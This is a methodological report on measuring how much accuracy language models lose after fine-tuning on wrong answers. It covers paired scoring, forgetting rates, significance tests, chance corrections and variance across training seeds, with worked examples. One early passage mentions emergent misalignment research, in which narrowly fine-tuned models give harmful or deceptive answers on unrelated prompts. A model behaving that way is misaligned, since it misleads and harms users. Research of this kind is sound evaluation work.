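# Measuring capability loss from fine-tuning on incorrect answers

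## What is measured, and why one before-and-after score is not enough

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing language model further so that it reproduces given answers to given prompts. Companies and researchers use it to adapt a general model to a task such as answering medical questions or writing code. The training answers are sometimes wrong, either by mistake or because a researcher made them wrong on purpose, though people using SFT usually assume they are right. After training on wrong answers, the model's accuracy on questions it never saw in training may fall, stay level or rise.

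Researchers usually measure capability loss by testing a model before and after fine-tuning and comparing the two scores. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe how this can go wrong. They fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, saw no gain in accuracy, blamed the training data and built five more data sets. Then they repeated one training run, changing only its random choices, and the score changed by more than any of the differences they had been trying to explain.

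### The parts of the experiment

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. SFT adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities, so that the tokens of the training answer become more likely. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, write the quantity that training minimises as

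L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

averaged over the training examples. Nothing in this formula refers to truth. A wrong answer enters the sum exactly as a right one does, and the model is pushed towards everything else in the text as well, including its length, its layout and any steps of working that happen to be sound.

The starting model is the model before the fine-tuning under study. It may be a raw pretrained model, which only continues text, or an instruction-tuned one, which has already been trained to answer requests. Many researchers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The seed is the number that determines the random choices in a training run, which for LoRA are mainly the order of the data and the initial values of the added matrices.

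A held-out item is a test question that was not in the fine-tuning data. Testing on the training questions would mostly show what the model had memorised. Held-out items often come from benchmarks, which are standard question sets with agreed scoring. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. MMLU has multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, and IFEval checks whether a reply follows instructions that a program can verify, such as writing only in lower-case letters.

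On mathematics problems, a model usually writes out its steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Because a model can give different answers to the same question when its output is sampled at random, some researchers report pass@k, the share of items on which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Extra tries can raise this score but never lower it, so scores with different k are not comparable. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) gives its starting model's accuracy on GSM8K as 21.99% at pass@1, but reports its main results at pass@2, where the same model scores 43.61% after fine-tuning on correct traces. Some unknown part of that difference comes from the second try rather than the fine-tuning.

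In this report, capability loss means a drop in measured accuracy on held-out items. Determining whether the ability is gone or only harder to elicit requires different tests.

### Why anyone trains on wrong answers

Real training data contain errors. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) lists annotation mistakes, faulty preprocessing and automated collection as common causes. To test how much error is tolerable, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned gpt-4o on mixtures of right and wrong answers about finance, health, law and code, in which 10% to 90% of the answers were correct.

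Developers who train on model-written solutions also have to decide whether to filter out those with a wrong final answer. They generally do, which leaves them with less data. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), training on all 1,000 collected traces gave 50.0% on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, while training on only the 421 traces with correct answers gave 43.3%. We can't conclude much about wrong answers from this comparison alone, because the unfiltered set was more than twice as large and the filter had disproportionately removed long attempts at hard problems. AIME25 also has only 30 problems, so the gap is equivalent to two of them.

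AI safety researchers often fine-tune models on wrong answers to study something other than capability loss. For example, fine-tuning on narrow data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can cause emergent misalignment, which is harmful or deceptive behaviour on unrelated prompts. But a model that has only become less competent will also give some bad advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines emergent misalignment as a genuine change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability. It flags a result as possibly confounded when misalignment rises while the average score on three capability benchmarks drops by more than five percentage points.

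### Kinds of wrong answer

The wrong answers used in training vary widely. In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) produced the crudest kind, random answers, by pairing each question with the answer to another, so a prompt about the universe might get instructions for mixing a Manhattan. For comparison, they had another model write plausible wrong answers that kept the requested form but contradicted the content. A request for a poem using certain words, for example, got a poem using their opposites. A model still has to attend to the question to reproduce a plausible wrong answer, whereas training on random answers rewards ignoring it. Accuracy fell along quite different curves for the two kinds. Ouyang and colleagues make a related distinction between obvious and subtle errors.

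Researchers also collect a model's own mistakes by sampling many solutions to each problem and keeping the ones that end in a wrong answer. The reasoning in these solutions tends to be mostly correct even though the final answer is wrong. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), two language models used as graders judged the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. A check of 200 judgments from each grader found only 3 mistakes by the first and 15 by the second.

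This is why the steps and the final answer need separate labels. Misra and colleagues vary them independently. One of their GSM8K problems describes a class in which two-thirds of the students have brown eyes and half of those have black hair; 6 students have both, and the question is how many students there are. The correct steps are 6 × 2 = 12 and 12 × 3/2 = 18. One corrupted version multiplies by 2 where it should divide, and reaches 72. From this material they can build

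- a trace with wrong steps that ends in the wrong answer, 72;
- a trace with the same wrong steps, but with the right answer, 18, put in at the end;
- a trace with the right steps and a wrong final answer.

Models also reach right answers through wrong reasoning when nobody has deliberately introduced the errors. In an example from Chandra and colleagues, a model had to count the ways to choose four courses from six, including English and at least one mathematics course. It counted some selections twice, added 3 + 3 + 3 and got 9, which happens to be correct. A filter that checks only final answers would keep this solution. Chandra and colleagues inspected ten right-answer traces from the same model and found four fundamentally flawed. The sample is very small, but it is enough to show that data selected by final answer may contain a fair amount of bad reasoning.

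### An invented result and its rival explanations

Suppose a model answers 70% of 1,000 held-out questions correctly before fine-tuning on wrong answers, and 62% afterward. At least five things could have caused this 8-percentage-point drop, and several could have contributed at once.

The errors themselves are the obvious candidate: the model may have learned false facts or bad methods. But the starting model is a poor reference for showing this, because it has had no fine-tuning at all. The comparison that bears on the errors is with a correct-answer control, a run identical to the wrong-answer run except that its training answers are right. The two references can disagree even about the direction of the change. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had to classify reviews as positive or negative. It scored 0.12% before fine-tuning, 91.33%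 after training on correct labels and 75.51% after training on data with 40% of the labels flipped. So the bad data produced a gain of 75 points over the starting model and a loss of 16 points against the control. (Guessing would get about half of such reviews right, so the 0.12% almost certainly reflects replies that contained no usable label.)

The unfamiliar style of the training text might also lower the score, whether or not the answers are correct. Chandra and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, on correct solutions written by people and, in a separate run, on model-written solutions with wrong final answers. Its highest accuracy on GSM8K at any point in training was 29% with the human-written solutions and 40% with the model-written ones. Reporting peak accuracy makes both runs look better, but the 11-point gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that only correctness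 matters. To separate the effect of style from that of error, the control needs correct answers in the same style as the wrong ones, ideally from the same writer.

A model that changes its answer format can score as if it had lost ability. The scoring program of Misra and colleagues accepts only a number that follows a marker of four hash signs, so a model that solves a problem but omits the marker scores zero on that problem. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned three models on correct facts and found that the share of answers their program could not read on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, rose from 6% to 45%. The remedy is to count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos do beside their accuracy figures, and to score the same outputs again with a more lenient program. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse (2026)* reports a similar measure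 for the reasoning steps, the "valid reasoning rate", which is how often the model produces a complete, non-empty trace that a program can separate from the final answer.

The score after fine-tuning also varies with the random seed used in training. Another seed might have given 66% or 59%. Repeating the run with several seeds measures this training variance, which can be as large as the effect under study. In the Greek experiment, the best and worst of three seeds were 7.7 points apart, nearly as much as the drop in the invented example.

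The last possible explanation is the choice of questions, since a different 1,000 would have given somewhat different scores. A paired comparison addresses this item sampling error by scoring both models on the same questions. It also counts how many answers changed in each direction, which the two totals don't show. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five random seeds. On one reading task, pairs of runs gave the same prediction for only 72% of the items on average. A net fall of 80 correct answers could therefore be the result of many questions changing from right to wrong and many others changing from wrong to right.

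These last two measurements are both needed, because testing on more questions doesn't show how much the score varies between seeds, and adding seeds doesn't account for the choice of questions. Domingues and colleagues trained each model once on each data set, and they state that their error ranges reflect only the sample of test items. Those ranges are correct for that source of error, but the full uncertainty is larger because it also includes variation between seeds.

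### Accuracy in the trained domain and elsewhere

The invented example doesn't specify what the 1,000 questions were about. If the training data were wrong answers about medicine and the test was also about medicine, a lower score may mean only that the model learned what it was taught. A lower score on mathematics would be a different finding, because nothing in the data taught the model to get mathematics wrong. Domingues and colleagues separate these cases by marking the GSM8K score when the fine-tuning data are mathematical and leaving it out of comparisons across domains. They treat a science benchmark the same way when the data are about science.

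Accuracy on the fine-tuned subject and accuracy on other tasks can move in opposite directions, even when every training answer is right. After Shi and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B on facts from recent biomedical articles, its accuracy on the new biomedical questions rose by 21 percentage points, but its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 71% to 9%. If the training answers had been wrong, researchers could easily have blamed the errors for that drop.

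The measured loss elsewhere also depends on the benchmark. Across the six combinations of model and subject that Shi and colleagues tried, scores fell by an average of 35 points on the four benchmarks that require the model to write out an answer. MMLU fell by only 0.4 points, so a researcher who tested only MMLU would have found almost no capability loss. They had scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer options, so the model didn't have to write anything. They explain the difference by saying that training on short factual answers had made the models terse. The median reply to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20.

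## Scoring the same questions before and after training

The invented model above answered 700 of 1,000 questions correctly before fine-tuning and 620 afterwards. If both scores come from the same 1,000 questions, each question has one of four outcomes: right both times, right then wrong, wrong then right, or wrong both times. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) measure change by counting the answers that switched. Their forgetting rate, F, is the share of all questions that went from right to wrong. The gain rate, which they call backward transfer (BT), is the share of all questions that went from wrong to right.

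Accuracy before training is the share right both times plus F. Accuracy after training is the share right both times plus BT. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

accuracy after − accuracy before = BT − F.

So the invented model's fall of 8 points gives only the difference between the two rates. It may have lost as few as 80 correct answers and gained none, or lost as many as 380 and gained 300. If the average doesn't change, F and BT are equal, but they can still be large. A model that scores 70% both times may have got the same questions right each time, or it may have lost correct answers on 30% of the test and gained them on another 30%.

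Harmon and colleagues care about such exchanges because knowing one fact, such as the name of a US president, doesn't make up for forgetting another. Someone who relies on a model for one type of legal question could find it much worse at those questions even though its benchmark average stays the same.

The revised paper, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), compares F with the fall in average accuracy for models that had further training on code. F gave a higher estimate of forgetting, in some cases enough to move a result from "low" to "moderate" (10% to 20% on the paper's scale). Some of this difference is due to how F is calculated. F equals the net loss plus BT, so it can never be smaller than the net loss, and anything that changes some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right raises F even if the model has lost no ability.

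### A worked case: Gemma after training on tool use

In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026) report enough detail to fill in all four cells. They wanted small models to plan the use of industrial software tools without a 2,200-token tool catalogue in every prompt, so they fine-tuned the models on about 1,700 examples of tool knowledge and plans. They used QLoRA, which is LoRA with the frozen original weights stored at lower precision. The training answers were meant to be correct, but the calculation is the same for a model trained on incorrect ones.

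To see what else had changed, the researchers gave the models 100 multiple-choice questions unrelated to the tools: 40 from MMLU, 30 from ARC-Challenge (grade-school science) and 30 from HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a text). Gemma 4 E4B got 84 right before training and 67 after. Its answers to 21 questions changed from right to wrong, and its answers to 4 changed from wrong to right. It got 63 questions right both times and 12 wrong both times.

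| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 63 | 21 | 84 |
| Wrong before | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

F is 21% and BT is 4%, and the difference is the 17-point fall in accuracy. Shemla and colleagues summarise the result as 79.8% retention, which is 67 divided by 84. But those 67 correct answers include 4 to questions that Gemma got wrong before training. Gemma still answered 63 of the original 84 correctly, or 75%.

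### How precise is the 17-point loss?

To estimate item sampling error, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. For a paired comparison, the first step is to compute a difference dᵢ for each question, the score after training minus the score before. With right-or-wrong scoring, dᵢ is −1 for a lost answer, +1 for a gained one and 0 for the rest. If d̄ is the average difference over n questions, the paired standard error is

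SE = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) / n ].

For Gemma, d̄ is −0.17. The 25 switched answers each contribute 1 to the sum of squares, and centring on the average subtracts 100 × 0.17² = 2.89, leaving 22.11. Dividing by 99 and then by 100 gives 0.002233, whose square root is 0.047, so the standard error is 4.7 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimated 17-point loss, from about 7.7 to 26.3 points. The same formula works for partial credit.

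When answers are scored right or wrong, the two rates alone determine the variance of the per-question difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives this variance as F + BT − (F − BT)². Here that is 0.25 − 0.0289 = 0.2211, and dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives 4.7 points again.

Now suppose a reader had only the two totals. The unpaired formula adds the variances of the two scores, as if each model had sat a different test:

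SE = √[ (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 100 ] = 0.060.

With pairing, the interval runs from about 5.3 to 28.7 points. Pairing narrows it because the same questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the luck in choosing the questions cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The correlation between Gemma's two sets of answers was only 0.39, and a higher correlation would have narrowed the interval more. Pairing requires only keeping the item-by-item results.

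McNemar's exact test checks only whether training had an overall tendency to help or harm. If it had none, a switched answer would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The test ignores the 75 answers that didn't switch because they carry no information about direction. Of the 33,554,432 equally likely sequences of 25 tosses, 15,276 have at least 21 losses, a probability of 0.00046. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to about 0.0009. Wang describes the same calculation under its older name, the sign test.

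So chance in the choice of questions is a poor explanation for the fall in Gemma's score. The test doesn't show why the score fell, and it applies only to this fine-tuned model. Most of Shemla and colleagues' results come from a single training run, and another run with the same settings could have produced a larger or smaller drop.

Some of their other comparisons have weaker support. They also trained Gemma with smaller LoRA matrices, which have less capacity to change the model, and it scored 69 instead of 67. They interpret this as a trade-off in which larger matrices improve planning but preserve less general ability. A difference of two questions is too small to support that. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.5 if only two answers differed between the runs, both in the same direction, and a higher p-value if more answers differed but the net difference was still two.

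The study reports that its other model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 75 to 46, but it doesn't report how many answers switched. Qwen3 started with 25 wrong answers, so it can have gained at most 25 and lost at most 54. In that worst case the standard error is 8.4 points and the interval runs from roughly 12 to 46, so the loss is well above zero however the answers switched. The results by subject are less certain. Qwen3's score on logical fallacies fell from 75% to 25%, but 40 MMLU questions over five subjects is about eight per subject, so this is a net loss of four answers. Four losses with no gains would give a p-value of 0.125.

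### How many questions are enough?

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. To detect a true difference δ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of questions needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²,

where V is the variance of the per-question difference. Combining this with Wang's shortcut shows how much depends on the switching rate. If a quarter of the answers switch, as they did for Gemma, detecting a 3-point loss takes about 2,170 questions. If a tenth switch, it takes about 860. A test of 100 questions with Gemma's switching rate can reliably detect only losses of 13 or 14 points, so finding no significant fall on such a test is weak evidence that nothing was lost.

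These numbers are based on the assumption that the questions are independent. Some tests ask many questions about one passage or translate one question into several languages. A model that misreads a passage may then get the whole group of questions about it wrong. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for these groups tripled the standard error. The same problem arises when a researcher rewords each held-out question several times to make the test longer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by resampling each question together with all its rewordings when estimating uncertainty.

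### Correcting for lucky guesses

A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a four-option question can still guess correctly, and its guess may change after training. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract the switches between right and wrong answers that guessing would produce. They assume that a model without the relevant knowledge picks uniformly among the k options, and that its guesses before and after training are independent.

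If guessing is uniform, the wrong answers show roughly how many right answers were luck. A guess is wrong with probability (k − 1)/k and right with probability 1/k, so for every k − 1 wrong guesses there is, on average, one lucky one. All the wrong answers are guesses under this model. At accuracy a, the wrong share is 1 − a, and the share of questions right by luck is

x = (1 − a) / (k − 1).

A right-to-wrong switch occurs by chance when the model guesses luckily before training and answers wrongly afterwards. Treating these as independent events and multiplying their probabilities gives

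F_chance = [(1 − a_before) / (k − 1)] × (1 − a_after).

The corrected forgetting rate, F_true, is F − F_chance, or zero if that is negative. The correction for gains, BT, also subtracts F_chance, so the net change stays the same unless one of the corrected rates is set to zero.

If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, with no gains, F is 10%. The share of questions answered correctly by luck before training is 0.20 / 3 = 0.067. Multiplying this by the later error rate of 0.30 gives 0.02, and subtracting that from F gives a corrected forgetting rate of 8%. Harmon and colleagues report about 6% for the same example in both the 2025 and 2026 versions, but their own formula gives 8%.

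For Gemma the correction is 0.16 / 3 × 0.33, or about 1.8 points. That lowers F from 21% to 19.2% and BT from 4% to 2.2%, so the net loss is still 17 points.

The independence assumption treats a question that the model had to guess before training as no harder for it afterwards than any other, so the formula multiplies the lucky share by the error rate over all questions. Usually the same questions stay hard, which can make the correction too small. Suppose training changes nothing, and a model with 80% accuracy guesses afresh on the same four-option questions each time. It must be guessing on 26.7% of the questions to get 20% wrong, and a guess goes from right to wrong with probability 1/4 × 3/4. The comparison would therefore count 5% of all questions as forgotten, and the formula would remove only 1.3 points of that. The correction can also be too large, because a model that always picks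 option A when it doesn't know the answer would never switch.

The assumption of uniform guessing is particularly doubtful for models trained on wrong answers. A model that has learned to prefer plausible wrong options isn't guessing, and it may score below the 25% expected from guessing. Harmon and colleagues stop the corrected rates from going below zero, but this doesn't make the assumption more accurate.

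### Answers that switch when nothing has changed

Sampled answers vary even when the model stays the same, and guessing is one case of this. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each independent attempt, it has a p(1 − p) chance of being right the first time and wrong the second, and the same chance of the reverse. Both chances are highest at p = 0.5, where on average a quarter of such questions count as forgotten and another quarter as gained.

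Suppose the model always gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, always gets 200 wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 200 right. Its expected accuracy is 70%. If it were scored twice, about 50 answers would change from right to wrong and about 50 from wrong to right, so F and BT would both be about 5% even without any training.

The real figure could be higher. Wang compared a very large number of model pairs and found that the variance of the per-question difference was usually close to a(1 − a), where a is one model's accuracy. He explains this by assuming that most questions are either nearly always answered correctly or nearly always answered incorrectly, with some in between. If that assumption holds, scoring one system twice would give an F and a BT of about a(1 − a)/2 each. At 70% accuracy this is 10.5%, which is already "moderate forgetting" on Harmon and colleagues'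 scale, and with four options their chance correction would remove only 3 points. The pattern is less reliable on multiple-choice tests when a model scores near chance, and sampling accounts for less of the variance when it is less random. These estimates are therefore rough and don't replace measurement.

A null test scores the starting model twice, with fresh samples each time, and computes F and BT between the two sets of answers. These values are the baseline for the rates measured after fine-tuning. If 5% of answers go from right to wrong between the starting model's two runs, and 6% do after fine-tuning, there is very little forgetting to attribute to the fine-tuning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which is about changes in a model's behavioural tendencies rather than its accuracy, includes a null test of this kind, adapted from earlier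 work by Kaplan.

Shemla and colleagues nearly had this baseline. They wanted to rule out reduced numerical precision as the cause of Gemma's fall, so they scored the starting model once with 16-bit weights, where it got 84, and once with 8-bit weights, where it got 87. Lower precision clearly didn't cause a 17-point loss, but we can't tell how many answers switched between the two scorings. The number could be anywhere from 3 to 29. Even if we knew it, we couldn't separate the effect of precision from random variation, so a repeat at the same precision would be cleaner.

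Random switching affects F much more than it affects the net change. It moves answers in both directions at equal rates, so it cancels out of BT − F on average, and McNemar's test allows for it. It can't account for Gemma's 21 losses against 4 gains. But it makes a real loss harder to detect, because the losses caused by training are mixed with more switches that training didn't cause.

Harmon and colleagues sample their models' answers and run every test with at least three seeds, which control only the sampling of answers, not the training. As a check, they also computed a stricter forgetting rate that counts a question only if two seeds agree about it both before and after training. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly both before and after training, the strict rate counts it as forgotten with probability 1/16, compared with 1/4 for the ordinary rate. The two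 rates were highly correlated across benchmarks. This is good evidence that the ordinary rate correctly identifies the benchmarks that lost the most, but it could still be consistently too high.

Another remedy is to sample several answers to each question and compare the average scores. Wang calculates the effect for two typical models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The difference needed for significance at the 5% level is 11 points without pairing and 8 with it. With pairing and many samples per problem, it falls to between 2 and 4. The first few extra answers tend to give most of the benefit. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer ranges evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two answers per question then cut the variance of a single model's score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number could cut it by more than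 two-thirds.

Always taking the model's most probable next token, known as greedy decoding, also removes the randomness, but Miller advises against it unless it is what the researcher wants to study. With greedy decoding, a drop from 51% to 49% in the probability of the right answer to a true-or-false question changes the score from 1 to 0, so a tiny effect of fine-tuning can look as if the model has forgotten a fact. For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, Miller prefers to use the probability of the right answer as the score. This removes sampling noise entirely, but as the MMLU results of Shi and colleagues showed, it can miss a loss that appears only when the model has to write.

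Greedy decoding can miss a correct answer that a model gives only some of the time. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the identifier codes of medical terms, taking one greedy answer and 50 sampled answers per term. The model got some terms wrong under greedy decoding but right in at least one sample. When fine-tuned on the correct codes, it learned 98.4% of the terms it had sampled correctly at least once, compared with 69.7% of the others. A switch from wrong to right may therefore mean that training strengthened partial knowledge.

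### Little to lose, and questions that leak

Fine-tuning can cause forgetting only on questions that the model could already answer without guessing. Under the assumptions of the chance correction, the share of such questions is (ka − 1)/(k − 1), which Harmon and colleagues use as a ceiling on forgetting. For Gemma, with a = 84% and k = 4, the ceiling is 79%. For a model that starts at 30%, it is under 7%, so even a disastrous fine-tuning run could hardly register as forgetting. A model that starts with nearly every answer right has almost no room for gains, and random switches on its few uncertain questions will mostly appear as losses if its first score was lucky.

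In the earlier example, accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The same formula puts the known share at 73.3% before training and 60% after, a fall of 13.3 points, whereas the corrected forgetting rate was 8%. The two figures differ because the example has no gains, while the model of guessing predicts some from new lucky guesses. It's therefore safer to treat the corrected rate as an adjusted count of switches than as the amount of knowledge lost.

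A floor effect limited a separate experiment by Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi. They fine-tuned the same Llama model on 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions, and held out another 400. The starting model knew the codes for only 21 of the held-out terms, so F could be at most 5.25%, however destructive the training. The model also gave the right code for 5.8% of the other 379, or about 22 terms, at some point during 20 passes through the training data. Accuracy could therefore have stayed near 5% even if the model had lost all 21 codes it knew at the start, because new right answers could have offset the losses. Shemla and colleagues avoided the floor effect by choosing MMLU subjects on which models of this size score between 40% and 100%.

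If the test includes only questions that the starting model got right, every change in correctness is a loss. With sampled answers, the model will have got some of those questions right by luck, so its score will fall on the second attempt even if the model is unchanged. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi followed only initially correct terms in their analysis of losses, but they used greedy decoding, which avoids this problem. Their count is biased in a different way, because they recorded a term as lost if the model got it wrong after any of the 20 passes, even if it later got the term right again.

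They also compared how well the model kept the 21 held-out terms and 22 terms that it had known from the start but also saw in training. The model was more likely to lose the held-out terms. The groups are small, but the direction of the difference makes sense because training on the correct code reinforces it. So if test questions leak into correct training data, the measured loss will be too small. Leaks into wrong-answer training data make it too large, because the model learns wrong answers to the test questions themselves and its failures on them look like damage to a general ability.

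A reworded test question in the training data also causes leakage, because the model learns much the same answer from it. Shemla and colleagues guarded against this in their tool-planning test by splitting the 152 original scenarios into training and test sets before generating any paraphrases, which kept every version of a scenario in the same set. Generating the paraphrases first and then splitting them at random would put versions of many test questions into the training data.

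## Repeating the training run with different seeds

The 95% interval for Gemma's loss accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. Training Gemma again with a new seed would have produced a third model, whose score can't be inferred from the first two models' answers.

An improvement measured with one seed may not recur with other seeds, even when its interval over test items excludes zero. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on training sets of four sizes and testing it on 1,000 items. With seed 42, going from 2,000 to 2,348 training examples cut the error score by 0.010, with an interval over test items of 0.001 to 0.020. When the researchers retrained at all four sizes with three new seeds, the average error was between 0.0397 and 0.0407 at every size, a difference of one test item.

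### What a seed changes

Each training update starts from the weights left by earlier updates, so a small difference in the initial weights or the data order can grow. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the effect of each source by training 300-million-parameter models from scratch, five for each condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Either source alone therefore produced nearly the whole spread. If their effects had been independent and additive, varying both would have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105.

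The same pattern had appeared years earlier in fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, an early language model, 2,100 times on four classification tasks. For the three smaller tasks, they tried every combination of 25 initialisations and 25 data orders. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the standard deviation of the scores was 6.9 points overall, and still about 6.6 when either the initialisation or the data order was held fixed. Some runs failed to learn and scored about as well as always giving the most common answer. On a much larger data set of film reviews, the standard deviation was only 0.28 points. These numbers don't carry over to current models, partly because BERT needed a new, randomly initialised output layer for each task.

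Setting the seed in software may also change less, or control less, than the researcher expects. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed determined the initial weights but was not passed to the program that shuffled the data, so all three runs in each group saw the examples in the same order. The reported spread is therefore a lower bound, though probably close to the true spread if a single source produces most of the variation. In *AQLoRA* (2026), three runs with the same seed varied almost as much as six runs with different seeds, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.25 points. The training code allowed the hardware to vary the order of its arithmetic, and the resulting rounding differences apparently caused the variation between runs with the same seed.

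### The variance of an average difference

Suppose a researcher trains S wrong-answer runs and S correct-answer controls and tests all of them on the same n questions. The variance of the difference between the two average accuracies is

Var = 2σ²/S + V/n.

Here σ is the training standard deviation, the spread in accuracy between runs of one arm on a fixed test. The first term has a factor of 2 because both arms vary between runs. In a comparison with the starting model, only the fine-tuned arm varies, so the first term is σ²/S. V is the variance across questions of the per-question difference, as in the previous section, but with each question's score averaged over the possible runs.

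More seeds shrink only the first term. If the test happens to contain unusually many questions that the model gets wrong after fine-tuning on incorrect answers, every run will show that extra loss, and averaging over more runs won't remove it. More questions shrink the second term and part of the first, because individual answers that flip at random between runs average out over a long test. Adding questions can't remove variation between runs that affects many questions together.

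Wang obtains this kind of split from the law of total variance, with training seeds as one source of what he calls prediction noise.

When each arm has only one run, as in the experiments of Domingues and colleagues, the training term is as large as it can be and cannot be estimated from the data.

### Three runs of one Greek recipe

In the Greek experiment, Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with three seeds and used greedy decoding, so generating the answers added no randomness. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Because of this spread, the researchers withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

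The mean accuracy of the three runs is 73.8. The deviations from the mean are 2.4, −5.1 and 2.6. Their squares add up to 38.5, and dividing by 2 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The standard error of the mean is 4.4/√3, or 2.5. The multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because the standard deviation is estimated from only three runs. The interval is 73.8 ± 10.9, or from 62.9 to 84.7. The starting model scored 77.2 on the same test, which is well inside that interval, so we can't tell from these runs whether the training raised or lowered accuracy.

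Most of the variation came from the logic part of the test. The overall score averages mathematics, commonsense and logic, and the three runs scored 56.2, 35.6 and 54.0 on logic. Calculated from the overall scores, their averages on the other two parts were about 86, 85 and 88. The low run also failed to write the requested answer line on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so some of the apparent variance in reasoning may come from formatting. Other properties of the models varied little. All three reasoned in Greek, with median traces of 132 to 152 words.

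The researchers then estimated how many seeds they would have needed. For a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ, their formula is

S = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]².

With σ = 4.4, detecting an effect of 6.3 points requires 2 × (14.26/6.3)² = 10.2 seeds per arm, rounded up to 11. An effect of 3.2 points requires 39.7, rounded up to 40. The formula is based on the assumptions that both arms have the same spread, that scores are normally distributed, and that the true σ is 4.4. It leaves out the item term, so it applies to differences on this particular test.

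The value of σ is the weakest of these assumptions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% interval for it of 2.3 to 27.7 points. With those two values, the formula gives 3 seeds or about 406, instead of 11. The normal distribution is also doubtful, since two good runs and one bad one look more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. In *AQLoRA*, one method's variance across three seeds was 71 times another's (p = 0.03). Adding a fourth seed for each method cut the ratio to 1.9.

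One accuracy effect remained. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had 15 separately trained models across the whole project. Six had trained only on reasoning examples and averaged 73.6, while nine had gone on to a second phase that mixed in ordinary conversation and averaged 66.7. Of the 5,005 ways to pick six models out of 15, only about four give a gap this large (p = 0.0008). But the corpus also varied among these models. When the researchers shuffled only within corpus versions, just 16 arrangements were possible and the p-value was 0.125. I think the effect is likely but not established. Part of it again reflects format, because after the second phase a third or more of answers lacked the requested line.

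### Why other studies report smaller spreads

Most of the recent fine-tuning studies that repeat their runs find much less variation than 4.4 points. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.6 points for LoRA on four tasks with a small Qwen model. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, a baseline in *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) varied by 0.3 to 0.8 points. Both papers used three runs, so their estimates are nearly as imprecise as the Greek one.

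The fine-tuning method explains some of the difference. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) trained a 60-million-parameter model to write database queries. The standard deviation in accuracy across seeds was 6.3 points with the smallest LoRA matrices, 1.3 with matrices 16 times as large, and 0.8 when all the weights were trainable. Average accuracy rose from 31% to 70% over the same range, so the method with the most variation was also the least accurate.

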